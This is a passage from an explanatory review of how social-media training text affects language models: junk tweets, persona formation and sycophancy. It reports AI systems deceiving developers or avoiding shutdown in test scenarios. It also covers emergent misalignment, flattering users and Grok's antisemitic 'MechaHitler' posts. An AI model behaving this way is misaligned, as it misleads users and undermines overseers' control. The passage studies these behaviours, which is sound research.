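|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
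| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

Reasoning fell with every increase in junk, though the first 20% made almost no difference. The safety risk score jumped between 20% and 50% junk and then stayed about the same.

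These figures come from the study's appendix. The main results table has the same scores for pure junk but different ones for the mixtures and the control, including 74.9 instead of 72.1 for reasoning with no junk. Some differences are large. At 50% junk, the score for keeping track of variables in a long text is 94.1 in the main table and 59.4 in the appendix. If the two tables come from separate runs, the score for any single mixture is unreliable. But in both tables, reasoning and overall long-text scores fall as junk increases.

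M2 junk did less harm. Llama scored 76.6 on reasoning and 93.8 on long texts after training on high-quality tweets, compared with 67.7 and 86.2 after training on junk. Replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality tweets raised these scores to 77.6 and 92.9. The risk score on harmful requests rose from 61.4 in the base model to 83.8 after high-quality tweets and 84.4 after junk, so almost all of the increase came from training on tweets, regardless of their quality.

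The other models were mostly less sensitive to M1 junk. These are the differences between junk and control, in points:

| Model | Reasoning | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −14.9 | −18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −6.7 | −20.2 |

To summarize such differences, the researchers used a standardized effect size, Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean after junk − mean after control) / s,

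where s is the spread of scores between models and J is a correction for small samples, about 0.87 for two groups of four. They describe effects above 0.3 as nontrivial. Because the four models differ so much in ability, s is large, and a drop in every model can still give a modest g. Four models, three of them from one developer, are also too few to predict how another model would respond.

### Junk compared with random tweets and web pages

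Even the long control tweets lowered Llama's reasoning score by five points. To separate the effect of junk from the effect of any further training, the researchers repeated the procedure with the same amount of text from C4, the web corpus, and with randomly chosen tweets:

| Training text | Reasoning | Same questions, no request to reason | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
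| None | 77.2 | 47.5 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 45.2 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| M1 control tweets | 72.1 | 46.2 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 42.3 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| M1 junk tweets | 57.2 | 41.6 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Random tweets lowered the model's score on step-by-step reasoning no more than web pages did, and each lowered it about half as much as junk did. But on long texts, web pages lowered the score by 3.6 points, random tweets by 17.5 and junk by 22.9, so tweets that weren't selected for junk did about three quarters as much damage as junk. Random tweets were also nearly as harmful as junk when the model answered science questions without being asked to reason.

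Random tweets are the most useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to add platform text, because a large scrape resembles a random sample more than it resembles either extreme. Xing and colleagues point out that random tweets also caused clear degradation, so the effect doesn't depend on picking the worst posts. This also weakens the idea that viral posts are uniquely harmful.

Continual pretraining can lower test scores even when the text contains no tweets. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 11 mixes of text, including scientific, legal and medical writing. Its accuracy on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU fell in all 11 cases, from 53.0% to between 45.6% and 51.7%. Even the mix designed to produce a "Scientific Scholar" lowered it to 46.5%. However, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*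 (2026) reports that models can learn from newer educational web pages without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training.

### Popularity and length have different effects

M1 junk tweets are both short and popular. The researchers separated these properties by selecting tweets on one at a time. For length, they compared tweets under 30 tokens with tweets over 100. For popularity, they compared tweets with more than 500 reactions with tweets that had none.

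| Selected by | Reasoning, control → junk | Long texts, control → junk | Risk on harmful requests, control → junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| Popularity only | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
| Both (M1) | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |

The length of the tweets affected how well models handled long texts more than their popularity did, and it accounted for most of the safety problem. Popularity had more effect on reasoning, and training on popular tweets of any length lowered the reasoning score slightly more than training on M1 junk did.

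The popularity result is hard to explain. The model trains only on a tweet's text, not its number of likes, so popular tweets must differ in content or style. M1 junk contained more anger, more negative sentiment and four times as many first-person singular pronouns as its control set. But that comparison is between short popular tweets and long, less popular ones, so it can't isolate the effect of popularity. Xing and colleagues treat the differences only as possible explanations. They also found no strong correlation between popularity and GPT-4o-mini's quality labels, so an ordinary quality filter might leave many of these tweets in place.

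### Answers without reasoning

After training on junk, Llama often skipped the step-by-step reasoning the researchers had asked for. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort its wrong answers into five types: no thinking, thinking without a plan, skipping steps in a plan, faulty logic and factual error. They call the first three "thought-skipping".

Short tweets alone caused some of this. The model trained on tweets selected only for length got 402 of 1,172 questions wrong, and about 120 of those answers contained no reasoning. The model trained on M1 junk got 501 wrong, about 375 of them without reasoning. The M1 model made fewer factual errors, 59 compared with 134, probably because an answer without reasoning contains few claims that could be false.

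Part of the decline seems to come from a change in how the model answers. Training on junk lowered Llama's score by 14.9 points relative to the control with a prompt to reason, but by only 4.6 points without one. After training on tens of thousands of very short texts, the model may have learned to keep its answers short, and short answers are more often wrong on these questions.

If that were the whole explanation, getting the model to reason again should restore its score. The researchers first had the junk-trained model criticize and revise its own answers. It skipped fewer steps but made more mistakes overall. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism instead, the model improved, and after six rounds it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the base model. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so the improvement could have come partly from the stronger model's knowledge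 rather than from an ability the junk-trained model still had.

### Was repetition the cause?

Repeating the tweets was at most a minor cause of the damage. The main experiments used three epochs, but the researchers also tested Llama after one and two. Long-text performance had already suffered its full drop after one epoch, when the junk-trained model scored 72.3 and the control 91.7, a gap of 19.4 points. After three epochs, the gap was 18.7. On science questions asked without a request to reason, the gap grew slightly, from 3.3 to 4.6 points.

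Repetition within the data doesn't explain the result either, at least by the measures the researchers used:

| Measure | M1 junk | M1 control |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 5.1% | 14.1% |
| Near-duplicates | 5.7% | 20.6% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.0353 | 0.0326 |

The more harmful tweets had fewer copies and a slightly more varied vocabulary. Both sets contained the same number of tokens, so the difference in type-token ratio isn't an effect of corpus size. M2 junk had more near-duplicates than its control, but the rates were only 3.0% and 0.7%. Xing and colleagues conclude that neither a narrow vocabulary nor duplication is likely to be the main cause.

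That conclusion is convincing for exact copies and less so for templates. The researchers used MinHash on five-character shingles and counted tweets as near-duplicates at a similarity of 0.85. The two concert posts in the earlier example would reach only about 0.73. Templates could therefore be easier to miss among the junk tweets than among the much longer control tweets. The type-token ratio doesn't detect templates well either, and the researchers didn't measure the range of topics.

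The published counts also appear inconsistent. The researchers report a source of one million tweets and say that 2.84% of the tweets they collected had more than 500 reactions. That would be 28,400 tweets, which at fewer than 30 tokens each could supply at most about 820,000 tokens of M1 junk, well short of 1.22 million. The junk probably came from a larger pool. If the researchers instead reused tweets to reach the total, the model was trained on more repeated text than the duplicate rate reflects.

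The study is good evidence that tweets can damage a model even when they contain little measured repetition, but it doesn't test whether low diversity causes harm. Testing that would require sets of tweets with the same length and popularity but different amounts of templated text.

### Attempts to repair the damage

Instruction tuning repaired much of the damage in the main experiment. It narrowed the long-text gap between the junk and control models from 51 points to 19. But the gap on science questions asked without a request to reason grew from 5.2 to 7.1 points, because the control model recovered more.

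The researchers then tried stronger treatments on the Llama model that had trained on pure M1 junk. They increased instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control tweets before the usual instruction tuning. More instruction tuning worked best, but compared with the base model, the best results were still 17.3 points lower on reasoning and 9 points lower on long texts, and the risk on harmful requests was still 17.4 points higher.

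Xing and colleagues interpret this as a deep and persistent change in the model. Their treatments may instead have been too weak, or even harmful. Training the undamaged model on 1.22 million tokens of C4 had lowered its reasoning score from 77.2 to 66.6, so more C4 was unlikely to repair the damage. Alpaca has a similar problem. The original Llama 3 8B apparently scored 53.2 on science questions when it wasn't asked to reason, while the base model, which differed only in its extra Alpaca tuning, scored 47.5. That loss is larger than the 4.6-point gap between the junk and control models on the same questions.

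The study shows that 50,000 Alpaca examples don't undo the damage, but it doesn't show that the damage is permanent. A developer with the original post-training data might do much better.

### What the personality scores mean

Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 for the base model to 75.7 after training on M1 junk. But it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets, so about half of the increase occurred without junk. Nor did the score rise steadily with the proportion of junk. At 50% M1 junk it was 29.4, lower than after the control tweets alone. Under M2 it was 25.8 after high-quality tweets, 9.3 at 80% junk and 46.1 at 100%.

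Nothing comparable happened in the Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 on psychopathy after M1 junk and 0.3 after control tweets, while the smallest model scored 12.2 and 4.4. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 21.5 and dropped to 0.8 after control tweets and 2.1 after junk. Its conscientiousness rose from 53.1 to more than 90 with either kind. Viral tweets are unlikely to have made the model kinder and more diligent. Most of its scores before training on tweets were near the middle of the scale, so it may have been answering the test unreliably.

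The results for agreeableness were more consistent. Scores were lower after training on M1 junk than after training on control tweets in all four models, by 11 points in Llama and 2 to 3 points in the others. In Llama, agreeableness also fell with each increase in the share of junk.

These scores may not predict how models behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as refusing too often, then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the human ratings was only 0.09. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which covers Llama and Qwen models, also reports that self-described traits rarely predict what a model does in other tasks.

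Xing and colleagues chose TRAIT partly to avoid this problem. In TRAIT, the model chooses what to do in a concrete situation, and the test's developers found that the answers were robust to changes in wording. This is a better test than asking a model whether it is callous, but choosing from a list still differs from dealing with a user. None of the study's tests measured callousness in ordinary conversation. The AdvBench results are better evidence of a change in behavior because they come from responses the model wrote.

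### Updating an assistant is different from pretraining one

The study tested what happens when a developer trains a finished assistant on nothing but tweets. Fortune (2025) reported it more broadly, as evidence that the brain rot people get from viral content can affect AI models too.

The result depends heavily on how strongly each batch of tweets changes the weights, which the learning rate controls. Here are Llama's long-text scores at three settings:

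| Learning rate | M1 junk | M1 control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.00001 (main experiment) | 71.0 | 89.7 | 18.7 |
| 0.0001 | 11.6 | 40.3 | 28.7 |

At the highest learning rate, the control tweets did far more damage than the junk did at the two lower rates. The lowest rate prevented most of the harm, but the model also learned less from the tweets. Its training loss fell from 4.57 to 3.03, whereas at the highest rate it fell to 2.20.

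After training on M1 junk, the larger Llama 3 70B also did worse on the science questions. When it wasn't asked to reason, its score fell from 57.8 to 52.7, a drop similar to that of the 8-billion-parameter model. But the researchers didn't train the larger model on control tweets, so some or all of the drop could have come from continual pretraining itself rather than from the junk.

Pretraining from scratch differs in several ways that could make the effect smaller. The posts are mixed with trillions of tokens of other text, so the model keeps training on long documents and explanations. It also receives its full post-training afterward, whereas Xing and colleagues trained on tweets after Llama's post-training, then replaced that post-training with a few thousand Alpaca examples. The order may also matter, since the Hubble models retained texts seen late in training better than those seen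 early, and in the brain rot study the tweets came almost last.

Other differences could make the effect larger. A company with its own platform can train on billions of posts instead of tens of thousands, and a model may pick up habits during pretraining that are harder to change than those from a brief update. Xing and colleagues say they didn't aim to simulate pretraining from scratch, and that their junk percentages are shares of the data in a small update, not estimates of how much junk a normal training corpus contains. They also caution against applying the results to Reddit and other platforms with longer discussions.

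No independent replication appears to have been published by late 2026.

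## Does pretraining text from particular platforms set a model's persona?

Xing and colleagues trained existing assistant models on tweets, and the models' personality scores moved in inconsistent directions. Posts included in pretraining come before any assistant training, and they could affect what the model can imitate, what it does by default, and what remains after post-training. A base model might write a convincing Instagram comment when the prompt calls for one. It might also use the same breezy tone when nothing in the prompt suggests it, or keep that tone after post-training.

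Experiments show that pretraining text can change all three. The effect on a finished assistant depends largely on post-training, which can override that effect with relatively few examples that directly address the trait. Nobody has tested whether repetitive posts shift a persona more than varied posts with the same content.

### One model, many authors

To predict the next reply in a forum thread, a model needs some representation of the person writing it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and earlier chatbots. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus and nostalgebraist.

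A literal version of this theory treats post-training as evidence about which character the Assistant is. Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and each of n training answers is k times as likely to come from A as from B. Then

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × kⁿ.

Suppose pretraining makes a flippant commenter 99 times as likely as a careful expert, and the expert is twice as likely as the commenter to give each training answer. After ten answers, the expert is about ten times as likely as the commenter. But if both characters would give the same answers, the commenter stays 99 times as likely however many answers the developer adds. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it helps explain several of the experiments below.

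Some of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to express hostile aims in unrelated conversations. They reason that people who slip vulnerabilities into code are more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models.

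Marks and colleagues cite stronger support from research that found a direction in models' internal activity associated with being an assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

A rival view is that the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a role. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even if none of the characters aimed to keep users engaged. The reward would then determine which of the characters learned from pretraining text appeared.

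One of their own experiments is hard to explain with the simplest form of the persona theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability in such tests. So post-training had changed how the model wrote the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

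If the theory is roughly right, training on many comments doesn't necessarily make the Assistant behave like a commenter. A user's question followed by a careful answer looks more like a help forum than the replies under a holiday photo. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants can pick up traits from stories about human characters they resemble, even though the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant. This suggests that helpful Reddit answers would influence an assistant's persona more than one-line compliments, but no experiment has compared them.

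Post-training also makes models somewhat worse at imitating people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models predicted human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, though the average differences were small. A post-trained model may therefore reveal less than its base model about what it learned to imitate in pretraining.

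### Directions for traits form early

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined when a model first represents character traits. They used 17 saved copies of the open model OLMo-3 7B from different points in pretraining. For each trait, they had the model continue descriptions of a character who had it and of one with the opposite trait. They then subtracted the average internal activity in the two cases:

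v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity with its opposite).

The result is a persona vector, v. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it generates text should strengthen the trait, and a second model scored the text to check whether it did.

Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They could have existed even earlier, but the method can't find them until a model can write coherently. The effect of the "evil" vector leveled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors pointed in different directions from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3), yet they still changed the behavior of the fully post-trained assistant. A replication on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, gave qualitatively similar results.

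Post-training lowered the expression of these traits without removing the directions. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only impoliteness, and "evil" fell mostly later, during preference optimization.

These results are mainly about what a model can imitate. The researchers had to prompt the model to act out a trait and then amplify it, so an early vector for cruelty doesn't mean the model is cruel by default. They also didn't vary the training text, so the results can't link a trait to a platform. The results do suggest that leaving out one platform would not keep a model from learning to represent rudeness, since a tiny fraction of a mixed corpus was enough.

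### Political posts and toxic posts

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on defaults. The researchers continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size, which contained left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral text from either Reddit or news sites. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. They tested the models on 62 political statements, scoring social and economic views from −10 to 10. RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

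Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64. Political discussions on Reddit may cover social controversies more than news articles do, so the gap doesn't show that the style of posts matters.

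Some differences remained after the researchers fine-tuned the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech. The model trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, they scored 85.1 and 86.9 respectively. This is evidence that a model's source text can affect its performance on later tasks, though a hate speech detector doesn't have a persona the way a chatbot does.

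Longpre and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about pretraining data more generally in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. The age of the text, the filters and the mix of sources all affected later behavior, and fine-tuning reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. They also found that a developer may have to choose between a model that identifies toxic text well and one that produces less of it.

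Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, examined that trade-off with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. Their hypothesis was that a model represents a rare concept poorly, in a direction that overlaps with those of unrelated concepts. They measured the overlap for concept i as

entanglement = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

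where each v is a direction of length one. In a toy model, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen more of it should be easier to steer away from toxic output without damaging other abilities.

To test this, they pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web corpus, and added 4chan posts in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained two models at each level. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the 4chan posts didn't displace any clean text, but runs with more 4chan text were longer.

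Models pretrained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default. They were also better at recognizing toxicity, and simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from their internal activity. When the researchers shifted the activity of 30 attention heads (parts of the model that combine information from earlier tokens) away from toxicity during writing, the output was least toxic at around 10% 4chan text and became more toxic above that share.

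Li and colleagues count this steering as a form of post-training, but it doesn't retrain the model, so their result doesn't establish that 4chan posts would improve an assistant after Meta's or SpacexAI's usual training. The result also concerns toxicity, which a classifier can score and developers already try to suppress. A bland or flattering tone may be harder to isolate.

### Documents about AI

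A small amount of text can have a large effect if it describes the character the model will later play. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model received the ordinary data, and another received the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The third received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations. The fourth received a similar mix, but with documents in which the AI systems behaved well.

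They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the rest. These are the rates at which the base models selected the misaligned option:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with related documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
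| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI persisted after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on the scenarios with related documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on that text.

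The harm did not last through post-training. Afterward, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as in the 4chan experiment, a model that represents bad behavior more clearly may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only late in training, the model could remain more misaligned after post-training, so the result does not justify including harmful text in general.

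The benefit also had limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that all four pretraining mixtures still led to emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and they note that a simple test like choosing between two written options doesn't show what a model would do over a long task.

These documents are very different from birthday comments. The closest social media equivalent would be posts about chatbots, including complaints, jokes and screenshots of strange answers. Such posts could influence an assistant's persona more than their small share of the corpus suggests, but no experiment has isolated their effect.

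In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) built the desired persona into pretraining by adding first-person reflections to about 10% of documents. Each reflection commented on the document according to a written set of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55% of the training text. After identical post-training, a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose risky options in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than a model that had never seen them, and 19 points less often than one that had seen them only at the end. In smaller models with less training, seeing the reflections throughout rather than only at the end improved results by only about 4 points.

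This conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding documents late in training captured most of the benefit. The two studies used different kinds of text and different tests, and neither explains the disagreement. It is therefore unclear whether a developer could avoid an unwanted effect from social media posts by using them only early in training.

Writing the reflections in the first person seems to have mattered. When Minder and colleagues rewrote them in the third person, the models followed the intended values little better than models trained without any reflections. Social media posts are often in the first person too, but they lack the special token that the researchers added to every reflection and reused for the assistant in post-training. The values also showed up in the dilemmas only when the post-training answers were written in a matching voice, and most of the benefit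 did not appear with an ordinary set of answers.

### Post-training can override the effect

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give the strongest evidence against a lasting effect. They trained base models on documents about an invented shipping business in which AI dispatchers either followed a fair-trade charter or maximized profit. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same decision. They then tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted.

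When a model of about 110 billion parameters received 190 million tokens of this training, the earlier documents determined the result. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it in 90% of cases, and the one trained on documents about profit maximized profit in 92%. But when 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) favored the opposite motive, the rates dropped to 13% and 46%.

This is roughly what the odds formula predicts. Examples that fit both motives have a k of 1 and leave the earlier preference in place, while a few that fit only one motive can reverse it. The formula can also reconcile this experiment with that of Tice and colleagues, where pretraining had more influence on behavior that post-training barely covered. Their post-training safety examples mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, and rarely with AI systems deceiving their developers.

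The post-training method also mattered. With the ambiguous supervised examples, the documents about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 points over a control. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, in a different model that answered without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. Large developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so experiments without it may overstate how much of a pretraining persona survives post-training.

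Asking a model about its values can miss these changes. The charter-trained models with and without the 2% of conflicting examples discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, even though one mostly ignored it in practice. A chatbot's description of itself as thoughtful and impartial is therefore weak evidence that its training text had no effect on it.

Developers work hard on an assistant's tone, so a chatty style from Instagram or X is probably one of the easier traits for post-training to replace. Attitudes that no post-training example covers, such as assumptions about a local dispute or an unfashionable hobby, are more likely to survive. This is an inference from experiments on other kinds of text.

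### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI (now SpacexAI) blamed an update to the code around the bot, although the episode looks like a clear case of a model taking on the character of its platform, since Grok was trained partly on X posts. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". It said outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

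Grok's instructions were also involved. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder, xAI said an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. xAI removed the instructions it considered responsible.

X posts can affect Grok by changing its weights during training or by appearing in its context when it replies. xAI's account describes only the second. If the same model behaved acceptably before the update and after its removal, pretraining alone can't explain the change, because the weights stayed the same. The likely cause is the new combination of instructions and posts.

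Pretraining could still have contributed. Grok must have learned the style of antisemitic abuse to write it convincingly, and training on X may have made that style easier to trigger. But any model trained on a broad sample of the web has seen plenty of antisemitic text, and Li and colleagues found that more exposure to toxic posts could make toxicity easier to control. Czopek reasonably concludes that Grok's training and the material it aggregates probably both played a role, but doesn't separate their effects.

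xAI's version also warrants caution. The company had an interest in presenting the problem as a brief coding error, and nobody outside it could inspect the model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Elon Musk had promoted a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, so other parts of the system may have changed.

A fair test would give the same instructions and threads to two models that differed only in whether their pretraining included X posts. If both produced similar abuse, the prompt would be enough to explain it. xAI has published no such comparison. The episode does show that an assistant's usual persona can change quickly when its instructions and the surrounding conversation favor another one.

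### Does repetition or narrowness matter?

None of these experiments compared many copies of one text with an equal amount of varied text that had the same content, so nobody has shown that low diversity itself can shift a persona. Two studies did vary how often a model saw the same text.

Feng and colleagues tested whether training RoBERTa on more partisan text for more epochs would make it extremely partisan. Its answers on social questions changed somewhat but didn't move toward either end of the scale, and its answers on economic questions stayed near the center. This is mild evidence against the idea that repeating a corpus steadily exaggerates its character, though it comes from one small model of an old design and from a questionnaire rather than open conversation.

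The study by Tice and colleagues suggests that the content of pretraining text determines which way a model's dispositions shift. Both of their synthetic collections were narrow, with about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 scenarios, yet one made the base model more misaligned and the other made it much less misaligned. Covering each scenario so many times may have strengthened the effects, but the researchers didn't test this by comparing the collections with more varied ones of the same size.

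Minder and colleagues tested repetition on a small scale by training one model on every reflection twice, once during the main part of pretraining and once near the end. This model followed the intended values about as well as one trained on each reflection once from the start. It was better at resisting prompts designed to get around its safety training, but so was the model trained on the reflections only near the end. The timing of the second exposure therefore explains the improvement better than the repetition does.

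Text written by models is increasingly common on social platforms, and a persona could grow stronger if other models repeatedly train on it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits mostly persisted or faded over successive rounds of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data. Repeated preference optimization could amplify them, but not if each round restarted from the base model. The experiments used small fine-tuning sets, so they are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

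It isn't obvious what a direct test would find, but low diversity could limit the effect of platform text on a persona instead of increasing it. Once a model predicts a cheerful comment almost perfectly, further copies barely change its weights, while different cheerful comments still do. A thousand copies of one comment might therefore shift the model's default tone less than a thousand different ones.

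## Does social media text make models sycophantic?

There is only weak evidence that training on social media text makes chatbots sycophantic, although a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear does sound a lot like the comments under a popular Instagram post. Base models show some forms of sycophancy, but much of the flattery and reassurance appears during post-training. The small amount of platform text that researchers have examined is also less flattering than the assistants are. No study has varied the share of social media text in pretraining and measured sycophancy afterward.

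### Four kinds of sycophancy

Researchers use the word for at least four behaviors:

- **Opinion matching** is agreeing with a user's view on a question that has no settled answer. In a widely used test from 2022 by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. A model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time.
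- **Deference to a claim** is moving toward an answer that the user suggests along with the question, as in "I think the answer is B".
- **Giving way** is dropping an answer after the user objects to it. The objection can be bare ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") or it can name another answer.
- **Social sycophancy** is protecting the user's self-image too much. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced the term along with a benchmark, ELEPHANT, that tests how models respond to requests for personal advice. It covers reassurance without criticism, vague or hedged advice, and accepting a doubtful premise.

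A model can be prone to one kind of sycophancy and not another. In ELEPHANT, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of eight models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the most. SycEval, an earlier benchmark that counts changed answers, ranked Gemini as the more sycophantic of the two.

### An early disagreement about base models

Perez and colleagues found that larger models matched users' opinions more often, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. Models without this training also matched users' opinions. They thought this was perhaps to be expected, because pretraining text includes conversations between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit. This is an early version of the argument that platform text makes models sycophantic, but they offered it as an explanation rather than a finding.

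The finding startled the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who wondered why a base model, which knows nothing about the "Assistant" in the prompt, would be so confident that this character agrees with the user. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist put Anthropic's questions about language research to OpenAI's base models. The base model davinci matched the user's opinion 53.7% of the time, and the newer davinci-002 matched it 53.5% of the time. Agreement didn't increase with model size. However, two of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

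In the comments below the post, a coauthor of the Anthropic study suggested that the findings differed because the two analyses had scored the answers differently, but nostalgebraist tried the other scoring method and got similar results. Using a prompt closer to Anthropic's changed the rates by only a few points. A commenter from OpenAI reported a rate of 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

Another commenter guessed that a base model's sycophancy depends heavily on its training text and the prompt, since people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others. If so, both results could be right, because Anthropic and OpenAI had trained on different data. Later results also suggest that base models differ. In 2023, a team led by Jerry Wei found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models. Three recent open base models matched the user's opinion on 67% to 78% of the language-research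 questions.

### What changes at each stage of training

Three studies from late 2026 tested open models at successive stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that counting changed answers mixes up two things: how far the user's claim moves the model, and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They used multiple-choice questions to separate them. The model's lead is

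lead = ln p(its own answer) − ln p(the suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the user's suggested answer 0.20, a lead of 1.10 when measured as the natural log of their ratio. After the user's claim, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.45, so the lead falls by 1.35 to −0.25 and the model's answer changes. A more confident model might start with 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of 4.55. The same drop would leave it with a lead of 3.20, and its answer would stay the same. It would look more independent even though the claim had influenced it just as much.

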